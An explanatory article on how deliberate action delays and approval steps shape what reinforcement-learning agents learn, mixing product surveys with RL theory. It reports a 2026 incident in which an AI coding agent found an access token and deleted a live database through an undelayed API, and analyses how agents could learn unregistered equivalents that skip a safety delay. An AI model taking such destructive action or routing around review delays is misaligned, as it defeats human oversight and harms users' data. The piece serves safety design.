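# How imposed action delays change what reinforcement-learning agents learn to do

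## What it means to delay an agent's action

An action delay is the time between an AI agent choosing an action and the action taking effect. Some delays come from slow networks or slow motors. Others are deliberate, as when an engineer makes the agent wait before a risky step so that a person has time to review and stop it. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. An agent that trains this way under a deliberate delay might carry on as before, use the delayed action less, switch to a faster action with much the same effect, or arrange its other work around the wait. Researchers have rarely tested directly which of these happens, so much of the answer has to come from theory and related experiments.

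### A deletion that waits 48 hours

Railway, a company that hosts software and databases for other firms, puts a delay of this kind on deletions. Abdelwahab describes the steps in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an article on the company's blog. When a user asks to delete a storage volume, the server checks that the user is an administrator and requires a second login factor if the account has one. It then writes a deletion time, 48 hours ahead, into the volume's record and emails the administrators. A background process waits for a cancel signal. If somebody sends one within the 48 hours, the process clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise, it permanently deletes the data.

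Until the spring of 2026, this wait applied only to deletions made from Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects. Deletions sent through the API, which programs use to issue commands, ran immediately. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab recounts that in April 2026 an AI coding agent found an access token on a user's machine and used it to delete a live database through the API. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the customer was PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway recovered the data, and according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), the API now also holds deletions for 48 hours.

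Abdelwahab's account shows that a real product can delay an action in its dashboard while letting the same action run instantly through its API. The agent had a token that worked on the API and used it. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent was trying to avoid the delay, or that it had ever encountered the delay, let alone learned from it in training.

### How common approval steps are

A more familiar delay is the approval prompt, where the agent proposes an action and waits for the user to accept or reject it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin. Fifteen had runtime approval, which they define as users approving or rejecting individual operations while the agent works. Sixteen let users limit the agent's scope, such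 as which folders or services it may access, and 14 let somebody write rules for it. They relied on public documentation, company blogs and incident reports, so the 15 are systems that include an approval step, and some of their users will have switched it off.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers a different sample of 30 agents and breaks approval down in more detail. Three command-line agents for programmers ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or executing commands. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. These approval counts look much lower than 15 in 21, but they cover only specific patterns of approval, and the sample includes 13 business workflow platforms, where the customer often decides what needs approval. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them.

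Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on about a million tool calls, which are single commands that a model issues to outside software. A Claude model judged that about 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, though that person had not necessarily approved the particular call, and that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At the time, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, required approval for every action by default. New users nonetheless let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Waiting for approval therefore delays fewer actions in practice than the default settings suggest.

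Advice to builders matches the products' practice of delaying only some actions. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on experience with agents that run X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory. They recommend a mode in which an operator must approve any call that changes an instrument's state or cannot be undone.

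These figures all cover agents in use, not agents in training. Reinforcement learning can only adapt an agent to a delay that is present during training. A deployed agent may still react to a delay it can observe, but it does so using behavior it learned earlier, perhaps in an environment without delays.

### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

In *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, Liotet (2023) describes the field's aim as building an agent that learns to maximise some notion of utility by interacting with its environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, then the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. For a coding agent, the state might be the files on a computer and everything the agent has read so far, an action might be one command, and the reward might be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise.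 An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

The standard mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, writes it as a list of five items, (S, A, P, r, γ):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- P gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action.
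- r gives the reward for taking an action in a state.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step it lies in the future.

The word "Markov" refers to an assumption built into P that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Delays break this assumption because, if an action from five steps ago has yet to take effect, the present state alone no longer determines what is likely to happen next.

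A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In a language-model agent (a large language model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps) the policy is the model itself, which turns the text so far into probabilities for the next command. The sum that the agent's training tries to make large is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives three steps from now contributes 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. With γ = 1 it would contribute the full 100. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy, and the value of an action is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy always takes an action of the highest value.

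The agent doesn't know these values at first. It has to estimate them from experience, or adjust its policy directly so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Either way, it learns about an action by trying it, and has to balance exploring new options against exploiting those that already yield high returns. An agent therefore can't learn to use a faster way around a safety delay if it never finds one during training. Any tendency the agent has to avoid a 48-hour wait comes from γ (which the designer chooses), a time limit, or some other feature of the training task.

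### Kinds of delay

In *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) distinguish observation, reward and action delays, a division that goes back to a 2003 paper by Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht. Under an observation delay of d steps, the agent sees the state as it was d steps ago. Under a reward delay, the agent receives the reward for an action some steps after taking it. Under an action delay, an action the agent selects at step t takes effect at step t + d. Sintes and colleagues call t the decision time and t + d the effective time, and most confusion about action delays comes from mixing up the two.

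Reward delay in this sense means that a well-defined reward reaches the agent late. It differs from what Liotet calls a sparse reward, as in chess, where a player is rewarded only at the end because it is hard to score each move. Liotet notes that reward delay usually affects how fast the agent learns and has little effect on how well it performs in the end. A safety delay is an action delay, but it tends to delay the reward too. If the agent earns its reward for freeing disk space, and the deletion is delayed by 48 hours, the reward is delayed as well.

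A delay can also fall on all actions or only on some. *At Human Speed* (2018) imposed a uniform delay on agents playing six Atari video games by putting a queue of length d between the agent and the game. Each new action joined the back of the queue and the game carried out the action at the front, so every action took effect exactly d steps late. Approval steps rarely delay every action this way. In *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026), a system for real-time assistants, the delay is action-specific because only sensitive tool calls wait for confirmation. The agent can change or withdraw a call that has not finished.

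Most measurements of how agents cope with delay come from uniform delays, which affect every action equally. Applying them to a delay on one risky action is an inference, and sometimes a shaky one, because an agent under a uniform delay cannot avoid the wait by choosing a different action. Liotet wrote in his 2023 dissertation that, to the best of his knowledge, no work in reinforcement learning dealt with delays that depend on the agent's action. Older work on semi-Markov decision processes covers actions of different durations, but it comes from planning and was not about imposed waits.

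Delays also differ in whether the agent can act while it waits. A delay is blocking if the agent can do nothing else until it ends, as with an approval prompt that halts the agent, and non-blocking otherwise. Railway's hold on deletions is non-blocking, since Railway schedules the deletion and the caller can send other commands in the meantime. A non-blocking delay only postpones one effect, while a blocking delay also takes up time the agent could have spent on other actions.

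In robotics, *PI-QT-Opt* (2022) compared blocking control, in which a robot finishes one movement before its policy observes the scene and picks the next, with concurrent control, in which the policy computes the next movement while the arm is still moving. Although waiting makes the task slower to carry out, the policies learned faster and ended up performing better under blocking control. A plausible reason is that each action then starts in the state the policy observed, so the policy doesn't have to predict that state.

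For language-model agents, whether the agent can keep working during a delay often depends on the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to outside tools. Du and colleagues point out that one open-source harness, Pi, has no documented built-in way to leave a tool running and check on it later. Builders who want non-blocking calls in Pi need to have the agent submit a job and then poll for the result. A delay can also block only some actions. Du and colleagues recommend guards that mark an instrument as busy and reject further commands to it, so an agent could analyse data while one motor is unavailable.

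Finally, a delay may be constant or random. Railway's 48-hour delay is constant unless somebody intervenes. The wait at an approval prompt depends on when the user next looks at the screen.

### The register, and an example with three actions

An action-specific delay needs a list of the actions it applies to, here called the register, and an action on that list is a registered action. Real products already have similar lists, although they mostly permit or forbid actions outright. Wang and colleagues describe a blocklist in Claude Code that matches commands such as curl and wget, which send web requests, and flags in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool that allow particular tools by name. In the production systems they studied, rules covering a whole tool or resource were the most common, and rules based on the details of a single action were much rarer.

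A list that names tools can miss other tools that do the same thing. A curl command deleted the PocketOS database, but a few lines of Python could have sent the same request. An unregistered equivalent is an action that has much the same effect as a registered one but is not on the register, so it is not delayed.

A small example makes the choice precise. An agent chooses once, between three actions:

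| Action | Description | Reward | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | risky and registered | 10 | d steps |
| S | safe | 7 | none |
| U | unregistered equivalent of R | 9 | none |

The discount factor is γ = 0.95, and R's reward arrives when R takes effect. In the database example, R is deleting the volume through the dashboard, U is deleting it through the old API, and S is leaving it alone and saving space some other way. U earns slightly less than R because a workaround usually has some drawback, such as extra effort or a less tidy result. The numbers are invented, and any numbers with the same ranking would do for most purposes. With d = 0, R is the agent's best choice.

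The example is deliberately simplified. No reviewer ever cancels R, although most real delays exist to allow cancellation, and reviewers have limits of their own. The agent has only one choice to make, so it cannot do other work while it waits. The table also does not specify whether the d steps of waiting count as steps when the training process computes the return.

### Five views and three questions

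Five views compete, or partly compete, over what an agent learns when R becomes slow:

- A delay removes information and leaves motive alone: the agent has to decide on older knowledge, which it can partly repair by keeping track of its pending actions (an "augmented state"), while the rewards that favoured R stay as they were.
- A delay is a cost, because a later reward counts for less, and so the agent uses the slow action less.
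- Where an equivalent without the delay exists, training moves the agent to it, and the risky effect happens anyway.
- The agent plans around the wait, by starting the slow action early or doing other work until it takes effect.
- The learning algorithm decides whether the agent responds at all, so that two agents with the same rewards and the same delay can end up behaving differently.

Several of these could be true of different agents, or of one agent in different tasks. Where they do conflict, the disagreement is usually about one of three questions. The first is whether the training reward counts waiting time. If it doesn't, the agent has little reason to avoid R. The second is whether agents trained under a delay learn to do as well as they could without it. If they do, the delay was a handicap that enough practice removes. The third is what changes in the world during the wait. Nothing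 changes in the example, but if customers keep writing to a database for 48 hours, it will contain data that wasn't there when the agent decided to delete it.

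## The view that a delay removes information but not motive

Most research on delayed agents treats a delay as a loss of information, not a change in rewards. On this view, an agent that earned its reward by deleting old database volumes will keep deleting them when deletions are delayed, though it may delete the wrong one more often. "Motive" here means only how the rewards rank the policies an agent could follow.

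The view is strongest for a uniform delay, where a short piece of algebra proves its central claim.

### Why a uniform delay keeps the ranking

Suppose every action takes effect three steps after the agent chooses it. Three actions are already in the queue when the agent starts, and it can change neither them nor the rewards they bring. The first reward it can influence is r₃, so the return splits into two parts:

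(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂) + γ³(r₃ + γr₄ + γ²r₅ + …)

The first part has the same expected value under every policy. The second is an ordinary return multiplied by γ³, or by γᵈ for a delay of d steps. Multiplying every policy's score by the same positive number does not change how the policies rank. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021) define a delayed agent's value accordingly, leaving out the first d rewards and starting the discounting at step d.

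In the example with three actions, delaying all of them by 10 steps multiplies each reward by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599. The risky action R is then worth 5.99, its equivalent U 5.39 and the safe action S 4.19. R still has the highest value, by the same proportion as before.

The argument holds only if episodes are long enough that the delay doesn't push rewards past the end. If every training episode stops after 20 steps and actions take effect 15 steps late, a 10-step task yields no reward, while a three-step task still yields one. The argument also applies only to comparisons between policies that the delayed agent can follow. It often can't follow the best undelayed policy, because that policy reacts to the current state, which the delayed agent learns too late.

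### What the agent loses

Derman and colleagues measure this loss in a system with two states. At every step the system switches to the other state with probability p (at least 0.5), whatever the agent does. One action earns 1 in the first state, the other earns 1 in the second, and a mismatch earns nothing. Without a delay, the agent sees the state and always earns 1. With a delay of d steps it has to bet on where the system will be when the action lands, and its best bet is right with probability

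(1 + (2p − 1)ᵈ) / 2

For p = 0.8 this is 0.8 after one step, 0.68 after two and about 0.54 after five, which is little better than chance. For p = 1 the system alternates predictably and the agent loses nothing, however long the delay is.

Liotet calls it well known that a delay does not lower the best achievable return in a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain outcome. A delay can therefore lower that return only when outcomes are random. He also proves that lengthening a uniform delay never raises the best achievable return, because an agent with the shorter delay could ignore its more recent information and make the same choices as an agent with the longer one.

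That proof requires both agents to start in the same way, and experiments do not always ensure this. In Liotet's example, the reward is the agent's speed and the only action is to accelerate. A delayed agent can outscore an undelayed one because the actions queued before the start have already accelerated it.

Lost information can also change what the agent does, even when the ranking argument holds. Suppose deleting a volume gives a reward of 10 if nobody is using it and −10 if somebody is, while the safe action gives 7. An agent that sees an idle volume deletes it. Now suppose every action is delayed, and an idle volume has a 20% chance of being in use by the time the deletion takes effect. Deletion is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 before discounting, so the safe action becomes the better choice. The rewards are the same, but the agent behaves differently because it is less sure of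 the result.

### The augmented state

The standard fix is to give the policy a list of its pending actions along with the latest state. Liotet traces this method to Bertsekas (1987) for action delays and to Altman and Nain (1992) for observation delays. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) covers both, as well as random delays.

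With a delay of three steps, the augmented state is (s, a₁, a₂, a₃), where s is the latest state and a₁ is the action that has waited longest. One step then goes as follows:

1. The agent picks a new action, a₄, which joins the back of the queue.
2. The oldest action, a₁, takes effect in s and earns r(s, a₁).
3. The environment draws the next state, s′, from the probabilities P for taking a₁ in s.
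4. The remaining actions move up one place, so the new augmented state is (s′, a₂, a₃, a₄).

The new augmented state depends only on the old one and the agent's choice, so the Markov assumption holds again and the delayed problem becomes an ordinary MDP. An optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the delayed problem. The agent needs no information older than s or a₁. A language-model agent will often have the list of pending actions already, since its earlier commands stay in the text it reads, although the text may not show which of them are still pending.

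The agent can use the augmented state to calculate the probability of each state at the moment its new action takes effect, by applying P once for every pending action. Researchers call these probabilities the belief. For example, if a cart is at position 4 on a track with "right, right, left" pending, and its wheels never slip, the belief puts all the probability on position 5. If the wheels can slip, the belief spreads the probability over neighbouring positions.

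The reward in step 2 belongs to a₁ and does not depend on the new action, which makes it harder for a learner to judge that action. Liotet credits Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht with showing that the new action can instead be rewarded immediately, with the amount it should earn on average under the belief. Both versions have the same optimal policies. Their principle is that negative rewards can arrive at a different step from the one that caused them, provided the discounting is right. The ranking argument applies again here, because moving every controllable reward by d steps multiplies them all by the same factor.

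### Why late observations and late actions pose the same problem

A delay on actions and an equal delay on observations give the agent the same information. For example, an action might take effect at step 10 with a delay of three steps. If the delay is on actions, the agent chooses at step 7, when it sees state 7 and knows from its queue which actions will take effect at steps 7, 8 and 9. If the delay is on observations, the agent chooses at step 10, but the latest state it can see is state 7, and it remembers what it did at steps 7, 8 and 9. Any rule it could follow in one case it could therefore also follow in the other, with the same results.

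Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht showed this for a single agent. The two delays also add up, so an observation delay of two steps and an action delay of three are equivalent to a single delay of five. Research on slow cameras and networks is therefore also relevant to imposed waits, as long as the wait is uniform.

Sintes and colleagues extend the proof to several cooperating agents, each of which may have its own delay and see only part of the environment. Their version holds for episodes of any length and makes explicit some conditions that the 2003 result left implicit. The 2003 result assumed an endless task and rewards that arrive no earlier than the delayed observations. Liotet explains that reward timing matters because a reward depends on the current state, so an agent that receives it immediately gets a hint about a state it has not yet observed.

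The start of the episode matters more for safety delays. The equivalence requires the queue to contain sensible actions from the beginning. In what Sintes and colleagues call a cold start, nothing the agent does takes effect for the first d steps, whereas an agent with delayed observations can act immediately. They tested this on a 7 × 7 grid where two agents had to reach their targets and one agent had a delay of three steps. The average final return was −1 with an observation delay or a pre-filled queue, and −4 with a cold start, because each of the three idle steps lowered the return by 1. An agent that begins a job under a safety delay would normally face a cold start, which matters a lot only if the job is short.

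Even where the best policies match, one can be harder to learn than the other. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, normally pairs the latest action with the reward that follows it. With an action delay of d steps, that reward results from an action chosen d steps earlier. Sintes and colleagues restored the lost learning speed by holding back each action's record until the reward for that action arrived.

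They also found that a short augmented state is not always enough for a team. When the agents on the grid could block each other, each agent's own state and pending actions no longer determined where it would end up. Agents with action delays then learned a better joint policy than agents with observation delays, a difference the researchers attributed to that particular environment. In a harder task, where two simulated walking robots carried a package, policies trained with observation delays lost very little performance when run with action delays instead.

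### Millions of augmented states

The augmented state solves the problem of delay in principle, but the number of possible queues grows exponentially with the delay. With 100 states, 5 actions and a delay of 7 steps, there are 100 × 5⁷ = 7,812,500 augmented states, and each further step of delay multiplies that number by five. An agent that learns a separate value for each one would need an enormous amount of experience. Liotet reports that Walsh and colleagues (2009) showed planning over augmented states to be NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

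Walsh and colleagues proposed a method called model-based simulation, which replaces the list with a prediction. The agent learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate the pending actions, which gives the most likely state in which its next action will take effect. It then chooses the action that the best undelayed policy would take in that state. If the environment is deterministic and the model is perfect, the agent loses nothing by using the prediction instead of the list.

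If each action has one main outcome and anything else happens with probability at most ε, the method loses at most γεR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward. With γ = 0.95, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 3.8 out of a possible 20. With ε = 0.05 it is 19, so it guarantees very little.

Derman and colleagues turned the idea into a learning algorithm, Delayed-Q. It learns a one-step model, applies it once for each pending action to predict the state, and picks the action with the highest value in that state. During training it pairs each action with the state in which it took effect, so its value estimates describe the task without a delay. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the delay, and with Q-learning on the augmented state. The tasks were a maze, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm, and eight Atari games, with delays of 0, 5,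 15 and 25 steps. Delayed-Q did best in 39 of 42 experiments.

In the maze, the agent that ignored the delay failed in every run with a delay. The augmented agent needed exponentially more training as the delay grew, while Delayed-Q's training needs grew only linearly. The augmented agent's table of values also eventually became too large to fit in memory. On a noisy version of the arm task, Delayed-Q did better with a delay of 25 steps than the other two did with a delay of 2.

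These results depend on good prediction. On the noisy cart task, a comparison with a perfect model suggested that better prediction could add 20–30% to the reward. For the Atari games, Derman and colleagues used the game simulator as the predictor, which a real-world agent would not have. A single prediction can also mislead. They describe an object that drifts with momentum and ends up far to the left or far to the right, while the single best estimate puts it in the middle.

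In one test that bears directly on motive, Derman and colleagues trained an agent with a delay of 10 steps, and it did even better when they shortened the delay afterwards. Neither its value estimates nor its model contained the delay, which only determined how many steps ahead the agent predicted. In effect, it had learned the undelayed task and added a forecast. This is good evidence that such an agent can exist, but weaker evidence about agents in general, because the researchers designed the algorithm to keep the task and the forecast separate.

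### How much of the queue a policy needs

Derman and colleagues also asked whether a policy could work without the list of pending actions. A stationary policy always treats the same state in the same way, while a non-stationary policy may also take the time step into account. Stationary policies that use only the latest state can be inadequate. For example, a robot may come to the same junction twice, first with a left turn pending and later with a right turn pending. It needs a different next command each time, but a policy that uses only the junction will give the same one. A policy that also uses the time step can tell the two visits apart.

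Their own demonstration is less convincing. In the two-state system above, they report a return of 1.82 for non-stationary policies and 1.59 for stationary ones at a delay of one step. But that system switches regardless of what the agent does, so the agent can already make the best possible bet from the latest state. Knowing the time doesn't improve that bet, so the gap must have some other cause.

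They also state a general theorem that non-stationary policies that see only the latest state and the time can always match the best policy with a full memory. This is right for deterministic environments, where the agent could compute the whole sequence of actions in advance. The theorem looks too strong for random environments, because the proof treats the action now taking effect as independent of the current state, although both can depend on the same earlier event.

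In a random environment, an agent whose actions are delayed can sometimes earn more reward by remembering its pending actions. For example, an agent with a one-step delay sees a fair coin and has to predict a second coin, which matches the first three times out of four. A correct prediction earns 1, and repeating the prediction with the next action earns another 1, whether or not the prediction was correct. When the agent chooses that next action, it sees the second coin but not its own prediction. On average, an agent that remembers its prediction earns 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, while one that uses only the visible coin and the time step can earn at most 1.5.

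Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, keep the augmented state but merge entries that lead to the same belief. For the cart on its track, "left, right" and "right, left" end in the same place, so the agent can treat them as one. A deterministic environment has at most as many distinct beliefs as states, so merging reduces the 7,812,500 augmented states to at most 100. Lee and colleagues prove that merging preserves the best policy, and that the bound on the experience Q-learning needs is of the same order as without a delay.

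In random environments they merge nearly equal beliefs, and prove only a bound on the resulting loss. Liotet uses an example to show why an exact result is harder there. An agent can take either of two routes, each of which leaves it equally likely to be in either of two states. The agent learns its state one step later on the second route than on the first, where it learns it at the next step. The beliefs are identical, but only the first route lets the agent adapt its second action to what it learns. A policy based only on the belief can't distinguish the routes, so it earns less reward than one based on the full augmented state.

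### Delays of random length

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht showed that random delays, such as the wait at an approval prompt, also reduce to an ordinary MDP with a larger set of states. Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar (2021) derived such a reduction with a simpler cost structure and built a learning method on it. According to Liotet, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020) added the current delay length to the augmented state and obtained good results with realistic WiFi delays. *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (2024) extends the theorem of Derman and colleagues to random delays, so the doubt about random environments also applies to it.

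The ranking argument still holds for a single choice when the wait varies, as long as its length does not depend on the action. Every reward is then multiplied by the average of γᵈ. For example, if γ is 0.95 and the wait is equally likely to be 0 or 20 steps, each reward shrinks to (1 + 0.95²⁰)/2, or about 68% of its value. Longer sequences are harder to analyse because a later action may take effect before an earlier one. If reviewers spend longer on risky commands than on routine ones, which seems likely, the delay depends on the action and the factor is no longer the same for all commands.

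### Where the ranking argument stops

A safety delay usually applies only to registered actions. If R alone waits 10 steps, its value falls to 5.99, while S is still worth 7 and U is still worth 9. R goes from the best of the three actions to the worst, although the rewards have not changed and the agent has lost no information. Because the factor γᵈ now applies only to R, it can reverse the order of the actions whenever γ is below 1 and the waiting steps count toward discounting.

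An engineer could extend the augmented state to action-specific delays by recording how long each pending action still has to wait. The result would again be an ordinary MDP, but an agent that solved it perfectly would still choose U.

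## The view that a delay is a cost, so agents use the slow action less

If a reward loses value with every step of waiting, a delay on one action lowers that action's value. A wait of 10 steps reduced the value of the risky action R from 10 to 5.99, below the 7 that the safe action S earns immediately. An agent that learns to maximise its return should then use R less. This assumes for now that the agent can choose only between R and S, because the faster equivalent U complicates the comparison.

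### How a wait enters the value of an action

A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is an MDP in which actions may take different lengths of time. It suits blocking delays, because an action with a delay of d steps becomes an action that lasts τ = d + 1 steps, made up of d steps of waiting and one step in which it takes effect. The SMDP version of Q-learning updates its estimate of the action's value, Q(s, a), each time such an action ends:

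Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [G + γ^τ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

- α is the learning rate, a fraction that sets how far one experience moves the estimate.
- G is the discounted reward that arrived while the action lasted. For R it is 10γᵈ.
- s′ is the state in which the agent can next choose, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action there.

With τ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. A longer τ lowers the value of R because it delays both R's own reward and everything the agent could earn afterwards.

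Suppose an agent trained without a delay values R at 10, and an engineer then adds a delay of 10 steps. With α = 0.1, each use of R moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 5.99, so it goes to 9.60, then 9.24, then 8.91. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will choose R 14 more times, until R's estimate falls below 7, and then switch abruptly to S. An agent that adjusts its probabilities gradually would choose R less and less often.

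### How long the delay has to be

Write V_R for the value of R without a delay and V_S for the value of S. The agent should switch to S once γᵈV_R < V_S. Taking logarithms gives d ln γ < ln(V_S/V_R). Since γ is below 1, ln γ is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. The agent should therefore switch when d exceeds

d* = ln(V_S / V_R) / ln γ

In the example this is ln 0.7 / ln 0.95, or about 6.95. R is worth 7.35 with a delay of 6 steps and 6.98 with a delay of 7, so the agent switches to S when the delay reaches 7 steps.

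The threshold depends on the ratio of the two values, which varies between situations. If S were worth only 3, R would remain the better choice for delays of up to 23 steps. As the delay grows, an agent that faces many situations should therefore give up R first where a safe alternative is nearly as good, and keep using it where the alternatives are much worse. If the alternative earns nothing, discounting never makes R the worse choice, because 10γᵈ is always above zero.

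A blocking delay also postpones later work, which can reduce the agent's return far more than the late reward from R itself. Suppose that after either action the agent moves on to a job worth 50. S is then worth 7 + 0.95 × 50 = 54.5. R is worth 54.6 with a delay of one step and 51.9 with a delay of two, so the agent should switch to S at a delay of 2 steps instead of 7.

The formula also assumes that the agent receives R's reward when R takes effect. If the agent instead received the 10 points when it submitted the request, a delay would not reduce their value, and R would remain the better option in a one-off choice, however long the delay.

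### When one step is enough, and when no delay is

Changing the setting can move the threshold from one step to infinity.

| Setting | What R earns | What S earns | S wins from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice, γ = 0.95 | 10 × 0.95ᵈ | 7 | 7 steps |
| One choice, γ = 0.99 | 10 × 0.99ᵈ | 7 | 36 steps |
| One choice, no discounting | 10 | 7 | never |
| Endless repetition, blocking delay, no discounting | 10/(1 + d) per step | 7 per step | 1 step |
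| Endless repetition, blocking delay, γ = 0.95 | 10 × 0.95ᵈ / (1 − 0.95ᵈ⁺¹) | 140 | 1 step |

Without discounting, an agent that chooses only once loses nothing by waiting. It should prefer the slow action, R, however long the delay, unless a time limit ends the episode before R takes effect, so that R earns nothing.

An agent that repeats the choice endlessly loses working time instead. With a delay of one step, R earns 10 points every two steps, or 5 per step, while S earns 7 per step. Even a delay shorter than a step can make R the worse choice. If each action normally takes a minute, a 26-second wait brings R's rate just below S's. Discounting barely changes this result. With γ = 0.95, S still has the higher discounted return from the first step of delay, at 140 compared with 97 for R.

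Engineers already use a rule of this form to choose between services. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a router that chooses a provider after the agent has picked the type of tool. The router divides each provider's estimated quality by 1 + latency/reference, where the reference is a fixed length of time. With a reference of one step and a quality of 10, this becomes 10/(1 + d). The formula is built into the router, so it isn't evidence that a trained agent would learn the same rule.

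Most work falls between a single choice and endless repetition. Let ρ be the average reward per step that the agent could earn from other work. A blocking delay of d steps then loses it ρd in reward, and R remains the better choice as long as 10 − ρd is above 7. If the choice between R and S comes up only occasionally and other work earns 0.5 per step, R is better until the delay reaches 6 steps. If other work earns 3 per step, R is better only until the delay reaches 1 step. The same safety delay should therefore deter an agent with well-rewarded other work more than an idle one, though an agent that can work during a non-blocking delay avoids much of this loss.

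A deadline can also make an agent use a slow action less. *Timely Machine* (2026), which studies language models working within a time budget, notes that when a tool is much slower than the model, the tool's speed largely determines how many rounds of tool use fit into the budget. A ten-minute budget fits 20 calls that take 30 seconds each, but only five that take two minutes each. The agent makes fewer slow calls because it runs out of time, even if it values each one as highly as before. *Timely Machine* recommends that a model with slow tools put more effort into the quality of each call.

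All these thresholds come from simple algebra. They describe the best policy for a given reward, assuming that training counts the waiting time. An actual learner may take a long time to reach that policy or may overshoot it.

### Worth less, or less well known

An agent may also avoid a slow action because it has learned less about that action. If the results arrive late, the agent has to make many choices before it knows how good the action is. This can look the same as avoidance caused by discounting, but it should disappear as the agent gains experience.

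Research on bandits isolates this second cause. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. Failure is usually measured by regret, the total reward the learner misses by not always choosing the best arm. In the work on delayed feedback, a late reward counts in full, so a delay changes what the learner knows at each moment but not which arm is best.

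*Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) lets each arm have its own delay distribution, which can include occasional extremely long waits. In the long run, delays raise regret by at most a constant factor compared with an ordinary bandit, but the guarantees that hold for every possible set of arms get worse. One difficulty is that the learner cannot always tell how much feedback is still missing, so a good but slow arm may look like a poor one.

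Van der Hoeven and Cesa-Bianchi (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits and Experts with Arm-Dependent Delays*, drop the assumption that rewards follow fixed distributions. They prove regret bounds that depend only on the losses and delays of the best arm, and not on slow feedback from poorer arms, provided that the learner can see how many results are outstanding. This suggests that a good learner can cope with late feedback, which is mildly worrying for anyone who hopes that the late feedback from a safety delay will be enough to deter an agent.

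Late feedback can also mislead an agent. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) studies delays that depend on the reward, and notes that the observed average is too low if failures arrive sooner than successes. Suppose R succeeds half the time, with failures reported at once and successes after 10 steps. After trying R once per step for 20 steps, an agent would typically have seen 10 failures but only the 5 successes from its first 10 attempts, so it would estimate the success rate at a third.

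Railway's hold on deletions works similarly, since a deletion can be cancelled at any time during the wait but can complete only at the end. An agent trained on these outcomes could see cancellations before completions and underrate deletion for a while. If it then stopped trying deletions, completions of its earlier requests would still correct its estimate, unless training cut off each episode before they arrived.

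Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the learning algorithm the outcome of R immediately, perhaps from a simulator, while still discounting the reward as if it had arrived late. If the agent still avoided R after enough training, discounting would be the cause. They could also keep the feedback late but remove discounting from a one-off choice. Any avoidance would then have to come from the effect of late feedback on learning.

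### The gap in reinforcement learning

Bandits have no changing state to plan around, and there is no comparable work on action-dependent delays in full reinforcement learning. Liotet had found no such work by 2023, but he defined delayed MDPs so that a delay's length may depend on the previous state and action, and he thought practical applications gave good reason to study such delays. One of his examples is an agent that can use a more complex policy, which may choose better actions but takes longer to compute them. Another is a flying robot whose commands might take longer to arrive as it moves away from the computer controlling it.

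Later work extended the theory to random delays and teams of agents. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) sorts methods for delayed reinforcement learning into three families: those that add pending actions to the state, predict the state, or handle random or partly observable delays. None of the three is about delays that depend on the action. This is only weak evidence that this research gap remains, because a short summary of a field can easily miss a paper.

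The SMDP formula gives the best response to a known delay, and the bandit results describe what a learner can discover from late feedback. Nobody seems to have tested the two together by measuring where a trained agent's threshold lies when one risky action is slow.

### Charging language models for tool calls

The closest measured evidence comes from training that penalizes language models for using tools such as web search. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a primary way to teach models to balance success against resource use.

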